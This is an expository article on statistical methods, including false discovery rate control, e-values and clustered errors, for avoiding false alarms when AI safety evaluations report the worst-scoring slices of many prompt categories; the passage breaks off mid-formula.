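# Controlling false alarms when a safety evaluation searches many slices and reports only the worst

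## How searching many slices produces false alarms

A safety evaluation of an AI model gives the model a set of prompts and counts how often its responses break a rule, for instance by helping a user commit a crime. A model that fails on 5% of all prompts may fail on 2% of those about fraud and 20% of those about drugs, so evaluators usually break the results down by topic, language, user group or type of prompt. Each of these subsets of prompts is called a slice.

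A slice holds fewer prompts than the whole evaluation, so its observed failure rate tends to be further from its true failure rate, the rate the model would show over an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. Among many slices, a few will have observed rates far above their true rates by chance, and an evaluator who reports only the worst-looking slices will pick out those few. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. It is well known in brain imaging. The statistics notes *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) give an example in which a single data set required about sixteen thousand tests, one for each small block of brain. Two newer tools for the problem are e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid when tests are dependent, and knockoffs, synthetic copies of prompt features that serve as a control group.

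### What a sliced safety report looks like

AI developers publish sliced results in system cards, which describe the testing of a new model. Anthropic released its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its test of single harmful requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before a conversation), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the prompts, give or take 0.73 points, which was almost two points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the gap to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence.

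Anthropic also tested longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. It charted the results by area and named three in which the model did worse than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5: tracking and surveillance, biological weapons, and violent extremism. Where it names these areas, Anthropic mentions no significance test and no adjustment for the number of areas compared. If two equally safe models took a dozen such tests, the newer one would score worse on about half of them by chance. For violent extremism, Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and found the new model slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when a user presented the request as an academic exercise. That makes the regression more believable, although the experts were reading the same conversations that had produced the low score.

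Some rows in such a table are based on little data. The new test on influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of the longer conversations, plus or minus 14 points. If that margin is a 95% confidence interval and the conversations are independent, the score is based on fewer than 50 conversations. Mythos 5 scored 54% with the same margin, and Anthropic sensibly treats the two models as comparable on this test.

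Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again gave illegal substances as the main reason for a slightly lower score on single requests. A weakness that appears in two models is less likely to be due to chance. But both comparisons used Claude Opus 5 as the baseline, so a lucky score for Opus 5 on that topic would make both later models look worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on tests combining text and images, the new model generally improved on its predecessor but scored lower on hate, and that this regression was not statistically significant. Singling out the hate result doesn't undermine that statement, because a difference that is not significant on an ordinary test would also not be significant on a stricter test that accounts for the other categories. Singling out the worst result becomes a problem when the difference is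 significant on the ordinary test.

### The worst of 200 categories

A hypothetical suite of 10,000 prompts shows how easily false alarms arise. The suite has 10 domains of 1,000 prompts, which divide into 200 categories of 50 and then into 1,000 subcategories of 10. The evaluator tolerates a failure rate of up to 5% in any slice. Suppose the model's true failure rate is exactly 5% in every category, and each prompt passes or fails independently.

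The number of failures in one category then follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and a 5% chance of failure on each. The average is 2.5 failures. The chance of seven or more, an observed rate of at least 14%, is

P(X ≥ 7) = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to 6) C(50, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(50−k) ≈ 0.0118,

or about one in 85. That is rare for a category chosen in advance. But the evaluator has 200 of them, and the chance that at least one reaches seven failures is

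1 − (1 − 0.0118)^200 ≈ 0.91.

Even if a model doesn't exceed the tolerated failure rate in any category, the worst category will show a rate of 14% or more about nine times in ten, nearly three times the tolerated rate. Almost half the time it will show at least 16%. If an evaluator publishes the ten worst categories, all ten will nearly always show rates of 10% or higher. If the evaluator then wrote 50 fresh prompts for the worst category, the expected number of failures would drop back to 2.5.

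Printing a confidence interval beside each row does not solve the problem. The standard exact 95% interval for seven failures in 50 prompts runs from about 6% to 27%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. Such intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of all rows on average, but they miss it more often in the rows at the top of a sorted table.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that they typically report point estimates without intervals. Of these benchmarks, 198 (94%) acknowledge uncertainty in some way, usually with a disclaimer. Designers who do more mostly work on grader reliability, for example by having several graders vote or by measuring how often human annotators agree. A few report 95% intervals or worst-case bounds, and a few repeat the runs or vary the wording of the prompts.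 The review also found that 186 benchmarks (89%) use fixed data. Rerunning a model on the same 50 prompts can reveal randomness in its answers, but not whether those prompts were an unlucky draw.

The review also found that about 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail, which Yu and colleagues object ignores how serious each failure is. This limitation matters less for checking only whether a slice fails too often, and pass-or-fail scores are convenient for that because the binomial arithmetic above applies to them directly.

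None of the review's ten recommendations addresses how many slices an evaluator searches, and acting on some of its criticisms would increase that number. Yu and colleagues fault the benchmark HarmBench for reporting a single attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. They also cite evidence that prompts under one label, "violent wrongdoing", fall into distinct clusters such as operational planning and role-play. These are good reasons to divide the results more finely, but doing so creates more slices with fewer prompts in each.

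### Limiting the false alarms

For each slice, the null hypothesis is that its true failure rate is at or below the tolerated rate. A false alarm is a reported slice whose null hypothesis is true. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses hypotheses of the same form for model behaviour in general. One example is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100 words in at most 20% of its summaries.

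The usual measure of evidence against a null hypothesis is the p-value. Formally it is a random quantity p for which, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1.

For a category in the invented suite, the p-value is the chance of seeing at least the observed number of failures if the true rate were 5%. Seven failures give p = 0.0118, which is not the probability that the category is fine. Every category in the example is fine, yet at least one will usually have a p-value this small.

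The most cautious approach is to limit the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability of reporting at least one slice whose null hypothesis is true. The Bonferroni correction does this by reporting only slices with a p-value of at most α/m, where m is the number of slices tested and α is the error rate the evaluator will accept. For 200 categories and α = 10%, the cutoff is 0.0005, and a category needs 10 failures out of 50 to meet it. The correction works under any dependence between the slices, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Assuming independence would raise the cutoff only to 0.00053.

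Avoiding every single false alarm may be more than the evaluator needs. Someone with 20 suspicious categories to investigate can afford to find that two of them are fine. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of reported slices that are false alarms:

FDP = (reported slices whose null hypothesis is true) / max(reported slices, 1).

The 1 in the denominator makes the proportion zero when the evaluator reports no slices. If 3 of 20 reported slices are false alarms, the FDP is 0.15. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, meaning its average over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole evaluation. A particular report can therefore contain more than 10% false alarms even when the FDR is held to 10%.

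When every null hypothesis is true, the FWER and the FDR are equal, because every reported failure is a false alarm. When some slices do fail, the FDR is at most the FWER and often well below it, so limiting the FDR instead lets the evaluator report more of the real failures. The stricter FWER may still be the better standard when a single slice could block a model's release.

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position c at which

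p(c) ≤ c · α / m,

and reports the c slices with the smallest p-values. If no position qualifies, the report is empty. To see why this makes sense, take any cutoff t. If all m null hypotheses were true, no more than about m · t slices would get under the cutoff by luck. If c slices actually get under it, then m · t / c is a cautious estimate of the share that are false alarms. The rule picks the loosest cutoff at which this estimate is no more than α.

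For the 200 categories with α = 10%, the numbers come out as follows.

| Failures out of 50 | Observed rate | p-value | Categories expected to be at least this bad if all truly fail 5% of the time | Categories at least this bad that suffice for the rule to report them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 0.038 | 7.6 | 76 |
| 7 | 14% | 0.012 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.0032 | 0.64 | 7 |
| 9 | 18% | 0.00076 | 0.15 | 2 |
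| 10 | 20% | 0.00016 | 0.03 | 1 |

The rule doesn't report a single category with a 14% failure rate, but if 24 categories reach 14%, it reports all of them, because chance alone would produce only two or three. If every category's true failure rate is 5%, the rule reports at least one category in about 4% of evaluations. This is below the permitted 10% because failure counts are whole numbers, so the p-values can take only certain values.

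According to *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee assumes independence among the p-values of slices whose null hypotheses are true. The p-values of slices that really fail may depend on one another in any way. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli later extended the guarantee to one form of positive dependence, but not to every kind. Independence fails when an evaluator tests domains and categories together, because every failure in a category is also a failure in its domain, and when prompts in different slices are near-copies of one another. Madras and colleagues point out that e-BH, the version of the rule that uses e-values, needs no such condition. Trimming a Benjamini–Hochberg list to its most striking entries to shorten a report can also void the guarantee.

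### Three choices made after seeing the data

So far, the evaluator has chosen which slices to report from a table whose rows they fixed in advance. The size of the search is therefore known, and the rule accounts for it through m.

The choice of how finely to cut the results can also produce false alarms. If every true failure rate is 5%, the worst of the ten domains will typically show about 6%, which would not look alarming. Among the 1,000 subcategories, about a dozen will show three or more failures in ten prompts, and with probability 0.64 the worst will show at least four, a failure rate of at least 40%. An evaluator who looks at all three tables and publishes the most dramatic one has searched 1,210 slices. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the subcategories alone, with m = 1,000, does not account for the choice of table.

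Evaluators also invent new slices after seeing the results. Someone reading the failed responses may notice that many of the prompts asked for a poem, define a slice called "requests for poems", and compute its failure rate on the same prompts that suggested it. The size of this search is hard to determine because it includes every pattern the evaluator would have found worth reporting. Even 20 yes-or-no attributes of a prompt define 40 slices by one attribute, 760 by combinations of two, and 9,120 by combinations of three.

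Language models can now search for such patterns automatically, and Madras and colleagues measured how often the reported patterns are false. In their experiments, one generative model looked for patterns in another's behaviour, using search methods from earlier research without statistical correction. The false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, so nearly all the patterns reported by the worst method were false. The team used its own set of tasks and a separate check on new outputs to decide which patterns were real, and the rates may not apply to a human evaluator reading transcripts.

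## Stating the claim for each slice and measuring the evidence

An evaluator can report that a model once produced a dangerous output, or that it fails too often on some kind of prompt. Searching many slices raises the risk of a false alarm only for the second kind of claim.

### Single outputs and failure rates

Suppose a model gives a tester working instructions for making a nerve agent. The transcript proves that the model can do this whether the tester tried 50 prompts or 50,000, so the claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But the grading can still be wrong. If an automated grader mistakenly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag about 100 in a suite of 10,000 even if the model never fails. An expert has to read the flagged output and confirm that the instructions would work.

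A claim about a failure rate also covers outputs the evaluator has not seen. Madras and colleagues distinguish failure cases, which are individual bad outputs, from failure modes, which are patterns that predict how a model will respond to other prompts of the same kind. Five alarming transcripts about forged prescriptions are five failure cases, but to judge whether the model is weak on forged prescriptions, the evaluator also needs to know how many such prompts the model handled safely.

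An evaluator can report a category with one failure in 50 because that one output was catastrophic, as long as they don't also claim that the model is unusually weak in that category.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that finding a failure mode shows a system is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is robust. They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs, above some minimum size, on which the system's average score falls below a target.

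### Setting the tolerated rate

A target of this kind makes "fails too often" testable. In the hypothetical suite, it is the tolerated failure rate of 5%. Choosing this number requires a judgement about harm, which statistics cannot supply. An evaluator might base it on a safety policy, an earlier model's results on other prompts, or the number of failures expected traffic would produce. The tolerated rate can differ between slices, since 5% may be acceptable for mildly rude replies but far too high for help with weapons.

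The lower the tolerated failure rate, the fewer failures are needed to reject the null hypothesis. At a tolerated rate of 5%, seven failures in 50 prompts give a p-value of 0.012. At 0.1%, a single failure in 50 gives 0.049 and two give 0.0012. If the tolerated rate for dangerous outputs is zero, one confirmed case refutes the null hypothesis without a statistical test.

The evaluator has to write down the tolerated rate before seeing the results. If a category has 11 failures in 50 prompts (22%), its p-value is about 0.00003 for a tolerated rate of 5%, 0.009 for 10%, and 0.12 for 15%. Someone who picks the rate after seeing the 11 failures can make the category look alarming or acceptable, and the p-value doesn't account for that choice.

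Using the suite's own average as the tolerated rate has two problems. First, it changes the question from whether a category fails too often to whether it fails more often than average. A model that fails on 30% of prompts in every category has no category above its average, while a model with failure rates between 0.1% and 0.3% has several. Second, the average is uncertain. If the true rate is 5% throughout a domain of 1,000 prompts, the observed average will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the evaluator observes 3.6% and uses it as the tolerated rate, a category with seven failures has a p-value of 0.002 instead of 0.012, and all the other categories in the domain look worse too.

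An evaluator with no outside basis for choosing a number can set it using half of the prompts and test the slices on the other half. This keeps the choice separate from the test but leaves only half of the prompts for testing.

### An e-value as the winnings of a bet

With the claim fixed, the evaluator needs a measure of the evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value is a number E, computed from the results, that is never negative and satisfies

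𝔼[E] ≤ 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true,

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value. Larger values are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain the definition as a contract. A sceptic pays one dollar and receives E dollars once the data are in. Someone who believes the null hypothesis should be willing to sell this contract, because they expect to pay out no more than the dollar they received. If the sceptic ends up with thousands of dollars, the seller's belief looks doubtful.

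For a category in the suite, imagine a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets, prompt by prompt, that the model fails more than 5% of the time. Let Y be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it is a pass. Each response multiplies the bettor's stake by

1 + λ(Y − 0.05),

where λ is a number of at least zero that sets the size of the bet. With λ = 3/0.95, or about 3.16, a failure multiplies the stake by 4 and a pass multiplies it by about 0.84. After 11 failures and 39 passes the stake is

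4^11 · (0.80/0.95)^39 ≈ 5,150.

That number is the category's e-value. If a category has three failures in 50, about what a true rate of 5% would produce, the bettor ends up with two cents.

To check that the final stake really is an e-value, let r be the true failure rate. The expected factor for one prompt is

𝔼[1 + λ(Y − 0.05)] = 1 + λ(r − 0.05),

which is at most 1 when r is at most 0.05. If the responses are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values, so the expected final stake is also at most 1. At a true rate of exactly 5% it equals 1. At a true rate of 2% it is only about 0.007, so slices well within the tolerated rate are even less likely to cause false alarms. The step from factors to product can fail if prompts are near-copies of one another, since they tend to fail together.

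The bound on the expected value also limits how often a large e-value can arise by luck. If payouts of at least c dollars came up with a probability above 1/c, they alone would push the expected payout above one dollar. So under the null hypothesis

P(E ≥ c) ≤ 1/c,

a result known as Markov's inequality. A category within the tolerated rate reaches 5,150 with probability at most 1 in 5,150, or about 0.0002.

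The exact p-value of 0.00003 is smaller still, so the p-value is more sensitive for a single category on its own. Ramdas and Wang warn against comparing e-values directly with 1/p, which here is about 34,000. They describe a p-value as the outcome of the best bet chosen in hindsight. For any r between 0 and 1, a contract that costs a dollar and pays 1/r dollars if p ≤ r is either fair or favorable to the seller. The observed p-value corresponds to the most profitable of these contracts, which the bettor could have identified only after seeing the data. An e-value measures only the payoff of a bet chosen beforehand.

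The e-value is easier to combine with other evidence. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that the average of any e-values for the same null hypothesis is an e-value, even when the underlying tests are dependent, and that the product of independent e-values is also an e-value. If the evaluator writes 50 fresh prompts for the category and sees five failures, the second batch has an e-value of 0.45, and the two batches together have an e-value of about 2,300. A single run of 100 prompts with 16 failures would give the same e-value. Two analyses of the same 50 responses are not independent, so the evaluator may average their e-values but not multiply them.

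The bet also works for any score between 0 and 1, not just pass-or-fail grades (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026, *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*). So a grader could score the severity of each response, and the 5% would become a tolerated average severity of 0.05.

### Fixed prompts with unequal failure rates

In the argument so far, each prompt is a fresh draw from a large supply. Most benchmarks instead use a fixed list, and some prompts on it are much harder for the model than others. Let r₁, …, r₅₀ be the failure rates of the 50 prompts, each measured over the long run of responses to that prompt. The null hypothesis is now that the average of these rates is at most 5%, which is a claim about these 50 prompts only. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, each rate is 0 or 1, and the evaluator can check the claim by counting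 failures.

With a constant λ the bet remains valid. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, so if r̄ is the average rate,

∏ (1 + λ(rᵢ − 0.05)) ≤ (1 + λ(r̄ − 0.05))^50 ≤ 1.

Unequal failure rates across prompts make the bet more conservative. If half the prompts never fail and the other half fail 10% of the time, the average failure rate is exactly 5%, but the expected final stake with λ = 3.16 is about 0.53.

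This protection disappears if λ changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the evaluator can guess which 25 prompts are the hard ones, bets nothing on the easy 25 and uses λ = 3.16 on the rest. Each hard prompt has an expected factor of 1.158, so the expected stake after all 25 is about 39, even though the category's average rate is within the tolerated limit. For a fixed list, λ should stay the same throughout.

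An evaluator may have 400 responses but only enough money for experts to grade some of them, chosen at random. Under the null hypothesis, at most 20 of the 400 are failures. If the first 20 grades turn up five failures, at most 15 of the remaining 380 can be failures, or 3.9%. At each step, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas replace the tolerated mean with the highest mean that the null hypothesis still allows for the remaining items, so the evaluator would use 1 + λ(Y − 0.039) for the next response. In this design λ may change between steps, because the order is random and no one can know where the hard prompts are.

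### Choosing the size of the bet

A bettor can't lose more than the whole stake, so λ must be between 0 and 1/0.05 = 20. At λ = 20 a failure multiplies the stake by 20, but a single pass reduces it to zero and no later failure can bring it back. Smaller values correspond to a specific suspicion about the model. The factors 4 and 0.84 are the ratios 0.20/0.05 and 0.80/0.95, so they compare how probable each response is if the failure rate is 20% with how probable it is at 5%. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. To bet on a failure rate of q, the evaluator sets

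λ = (q − 0.05)/0.0475.

Zhou and colleagues use the same likelihood ratio for pass-or-fail scores, with a margin that the auditor sets. With a target of 95% correct and a margin of 15 percentage points, their factors are also 4 and 0.84. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares λ to the design alternative of a medical trial, which is the treatment effect that the planners want to be able to detect. For a safety suite, a sensible choice is the lowest failure rate that the evaluator wants to be able to detect.

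The choice makes a large difference for the category with 11 failures:

| Failure rate bet on | λ | Factor for a failure | Factor for a pass | Observed rate above which the stake grows | E-value after 11 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 2 | 0.95 | 7.2% | 249 |
| 20% | 3.16 | 4 | 0.84 | 11.0% | 5,150 |
| 50% | 9.47 | 10 | 0.53 | 21.8% | 1.3 |

A bet on 50% barely breaks even in this category, although the observed rate is more than four times the tolerated one. The bet on 20% can also fail when the null hypothesis is false. If the true rate is 8%, for example, the stake will tend to shrink as the evaluator adds prompts.

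The evaluator can't solve this by trying every λ and keeping the best result. For 11 failures in 50, the best bet in hindsight is on exactly 22%, and it ends with about 5,480. A λ of zero always leaves one dollar, so the best bet in hindsight never ends below 1 and sometimes ends above it. Its expected value is therefore more than 1, which means it isn't an e-value. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) settled an old conjecture by proving that the reciprocal of the best result, here about 0.0002, is still a valid p-value. The proof covers independent results with different means, provided that the average mean meets the null hypothesis, so it applies to the fixed list of prompts. The paper also discusses an earlier bound that lets the evaluator turn the best result into an e-value by dividing it by 2√(n + 1), where n is the number of prompts.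 For 50 prompts the divisor is about 14, and the e-value is 383.

Dividing the dollar among several bets at the start usually costs less. If the bettor puts a third of it on each row of the table, the final stake is the average of the three results, about 1,800. With k equal bets, the final stake is at least 1/k of what the best bet would have produced with the whole dollar. This mixture also works for a fixed list of prompts, because each bet uses a constant λ.

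If the prompts are fresh random draws, the evaluator can instead set λ using earlier responses. After 20 prompts with four failures, the estimated failure rate is 20%, so the next bet uses λ = 3.16. If the next ten prompts all pass, the estimate falls to 13% and λ to about 1.8. Under the null hypothesis, the expected factor at each step is at most 1 as long as the evaluator chooses λ before seeing the response it applies to. The final stake now depends on the order of the responses, so the evaluator must also fix the order in advance. Otherwise they could search for an order that gives a larger final stake.

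Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas propose a more elaborate rule for learning λ when the number of observations is known in advance. It sets each bet according to the current stake, the variance so far and the number of observations left, with the aim of reaching a chosen threshold by the end. Betting stops once the stake gets there. The rule suits a test of one slice at a fixed error rate better than a search over many slices, because a stake capped at the threshold can't show how much stronger the evidence is in one slice than in another.

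### Converting a p-value into an e-value

Sometimes an evaluator has only a p-value, for example from another team's report or from a test with no obvious betting version. A calibrator is a function that converts p-values into e-values. Any decreasing, non-negative function f with

∫₀¹ f(p) dp ≤ 1

will do. If the null hypothesis is true and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this integral is the expected value of f(p). If p tends to be larger than that, the expected value can only fall, because f is decreasing.

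A common choice is

f(p) = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

Madras and colleagues use this calibrator in their search for model behaviours and choose κ beforehand. At κ = 0.5 the formula becomes 0.5/√p, which converts the p-value of 0.00003 for 11 failures into an e-value of about 92. Betting directly on the same responses gave an e-value of 5,150. Vovk and Wang also describe averaging the formula over all values of κ, which removes the need to choose one and gives an e-value of about 310.

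| Failures out of 50 | p-value | E-value from the bet with λ = 3.16 | Calibrator with κ = 0.5 | Calibrator averaged over κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.00076 | 228 | 18 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.00003 | 5,150 | 92 | 310 |

The bet gives larger e-values than the calibrators where the evidence is strong because it is designed for pass-or-fail data and failure rates near 20%, whereas a calibrator has to work for p-values from any test. With only five failures, the calibrators give larger e-values, though none of the e-values in that row provides much evidence.

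A smaller κ gives larger e-values when p is tiny. At κ = 0.1, the category with 11 failures would get an e-value of about 1,190, almost the maximum over all κ. Statisticians call that maximum the Vovk–Sellke bound, and it sometimes appears in publications as a measure of evidence. Vovk and Wang stress that it isn't a valid e-value, because it picks the best κ for each p-value in hindsight.

An evaluator who cares only about passing one fixed cutoff can use an all-or-nothing calibrator, which gives 1/α if p is at most α and zero otherwise. With the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0005 for 200 categories, the category with 11 failures gets 2,000, and one with nine failures gets zero. The zero is a serious drawback if the evaluator plans to multiply the result by evidence from later prompts.

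Evaluators who test the same slice on a new batch every month could also learn the calibrator from earlier months. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) shows that the resulting test is valid as long as the calibrator for each p-value depends only on earlier data.

Converting a p-value to an e-value and back loses evidence. Ramdas and Wang start with p = 0.01, convert it with the calibrator 1/√p − 1 to get an e-value of 9, and convert that back to a p-value of 1/9. An evaluator who has the individual responses should usually bet on them directly.

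### Tests against a tolerance in fairness audits

Auditors who check whether algorithms treat groups unfairly face a similar problem and have mostly used p-values. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether each subgroup's disparity is beyond a tolerance or outside an acceptable range, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) defines the disparity as the difference between a group's average result and a reference value. Its null hypothesis is that the disparity lies between zero and a preset tolerance. With a reference value of zero and a tolerance of 5%, this is the safety suite's null hypothesis.

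They compute the p-value as if the disparity were exactly at the tolerance, because that is where an acceptable group is most likely to trigger a false alarm. The binomial p-values for the suite assume a true rate of exactly 5% for the same reason. Their test statistic uses empirical likelihood, which puts a weight on each observation. It measures how much worse the weights fit the data when the weighted average must fall within the tolerance.

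Tang and colleagues separate two purposes for an audit. Certification is meant to support a formal accusation, so it guards against false alarms. Screening is an early warning that accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer problems. They simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 observations each and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a target of 5%. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of the audits, and the more sensitive of their two screening tests did so in 85% to 90%. In another simulation, half the groups moderately exceeded the tolerance. The same screening test found 58% of those groups and the certification test found 19%, but about 16% of the groups flagged by the screening test were false alarms, compared with 4% for certification. Each figure comes from only 100 simulated audits, but these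 differences are too large for that to matter much. A safety team could reasonably use a screening test to decide which transcripts to read first, but it shouldn't publish the flagged groups as established failures.

In their analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the result depends on the tolerance. They measured how often defendants the tool rated high-risk reoffended. With 90% confidence, this rate was at least 2.5 percentage points higher among African-American defendants than among Caucasian defendants. The test therefore certifies a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three.

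The reference value in this analysis was the rate among Caucasian defendants, which Tang and colleagues estimated from the same data set. Their theory allows an estimated reference only if the estimate's error is much smaller than the audit's sampling error. A comparison group from the same 2,174 defendants is unlikely to meet that condition, so the lower bound of 2.5 points is probably too high. A safety evaluator who uses an earlier model's measured failure rate as the tolerated rate has the same problem unless the earlier measurement used far more prompts.

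Tang and colleagues' guarantee for many groups also requires that the groups do not overlap, but a suite's domains contain its categories. The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and a category has just 50 prompts. For pass-or-fail data, their formula gives a p-value of 0.008 for seven failures in 50, while the exact value is 0.012. For 11 failures, it gives 0.000017, a little over half the exact value. P-values that are too small produce extra false alarms. The exact binomial p-value and the bet both avoid this large-sample approximation.

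## Dependence among prompts, repeated samples and judges

The e-value of 5,150 for a category with 11 failures in 50 assumes that the 50 responses are independent, which they seldom are in real suites. Several prompts may be rewordings of one template, an evaluator may sample the same prompt many times, and a single judge model often grades everything. Dependence within a slice can invalidate its e-value, but e-BH, the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, allows the e-values of different slices to depend on each other.

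Suppose the drugs and weapons categories share some templates, so they tend to fail together. The expected value of each e-value still depends only on the responses in its own category. Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proved that e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values, as long as each one is valid. In one of their examples, a researcher tests many traders for skill, and the traders' results move together because they all react to the same market. The researcher can still multiply each trader's monthly returns into an e-value, provided that an unskilled trader expects no profit in any month, whatever happened in earlier months.

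That condition applies to each trader's own record. An evaluator who multiplies bets within a category relies on a similar condition, and e-BH does not show when it fails.

### What would change in a repeat of the test

Whether two responses count as independent depends on what is random. If the evaluator would write new prompts when repeating the test, they are treating the current ones as a sample from a wider population of requests, so chance affects the results through the choice of prompts. If they would keep the prompts and only collect new responses, chance affects the results only through the model's random choice of words, and has no effect if the model always gives the same response to each prompt.

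*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only estimates of generalized accuracy include uncertainty from the choice of test questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction. It recommends estimating accuracy on the fixed list when comparing two models on the same problems, and on the wider population when the problems represent a class of tasks.

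If a category's 50 drug requests are five paraphrases of each of ten templates, and the model always fails on two templates and never on the other eight, its failure rate on these prompts is exactly 20%. It is correct to report this rate, but the evidence that the model is weak on drug requests in general comes from only ten templates.

Once the prompts are fixed, separately sampled responses are independent even if the prompts are paraphrases of each other, so the bet with a constant λ remains valid for the narrower claim. Most readers will interpret a result reported for a category as the wider claim, so the rest of this section is about that claim unless otherwise noted.

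### Paraphrases of one template

Take a category whose true failure rate is exactly 5% and suppose that the five paraphrases of a template always succeed or fail together. The evaluator, unaware of this, bets on each prompt separately with λ = 3.16. With probability 0.05 the template fails and the stake grows by a factor of 4 five times. Otherwise it shrinks by a factor of 0.84 five times. The expected factor for one template is

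0.05 · 4⁵ + 0.95 · (0.80/0.95)⁵ ≈ 51.2 + 0.4 ≈ 52,

when it should be at most 1. Over ten templates the expected stake is about 10¹⁷ dollars.

Such an expectation comes mostly from rare, enormous e-values, but common results are misleading too. Two or more of the ten templates fail with probability 0.086. Two failed templates produce ten failures and an e-value of about 1,080, which a valid e-value would reach with probability below 0.001. In a suite of 200 such categories, about 17 would reach ten failures by chance, and all of them would be reported even after a Bonferroni correction. Like the e-values, the binomial p-values are wrong because they count 50 independent trials when there are only ten.

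To repair the e-value, the evaluator bets once on each template. Let Ȳ be the share of a template's paraphrases that fail. The factor

1 + λ(Ȳ − 0.05)

has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, as it does for a single prompt, because dependence among the paraphrases doesn't change the expected value of their average. The evaluator then multiplies the factors of different templates, so the templates themselves must be independent draws. If some have more paraphrases than others, this bet gives every template equal weight, and the claim is about the average template.

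The table compares the two ways of betting for ten templates with five paraphrases each. In the second row, three templates have no failures, four have one, two have two and one has three.

| Result | Bet on each prompt, λ = 3.16 | Bet on each template's mean, λ = 3.16 | Bet on each template's mean, λ = 9.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two templates fail completely (10 failures) | 1,080 | 4.0 | 0.59 |
| Failures spread over seven templates (11 failures) | 5,150 | 34 | 579 |
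| Five templates fail completely (25 failures) | 15 trillion | 434 | 4,040 |

Betting on each template's mean loses a lot of evidence if the prompts were independent. A larger λ recovers some of it, because a template with five chances to fail has a mean of zero less often than a single prompt does. The evaluator must still choose this λ in advance. The category with 11 failures keeps its e-value of 5,150 only if its 50 prompts come from 50 independent sources.

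An evaluator who can't tell which prompts share a source can make one bet on the mean of the whole category. At the maximum λ of 20, the e-value is the observed failure rate divided by the tolerated rate, or 0.22/0.05 = 4.4 for 11 failures. Wang and Ramdas give this ratio as an example of an e-value that holds under any dependence. It cannot exceed 20 here, so it is rarely large enough on its own to justify reporting a category.

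### How strongly prompts cluster

A group of prompts or responses that share a source is called a cluster. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If every cluster has k members, the variance of the overall failure rate is larger than under independence by the design effect,

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 50 prompts:

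| Correlation ρ | Design effect, clusters of 5 | Effective prompts | Design effect, clusters of 10 | Effective prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.2 | 43 | 1.4 | 37 |
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 36 | 1.9 | 26 |
| 0.26 | 2.0 | 25 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 0.74 | 4.0 | 13 | 7.7 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s. Evan Miller brought the idea to language-model testing in a 2024 paper, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which recommended clustered standard errors for questions that share a passage of text. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates Miller's formula as

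SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

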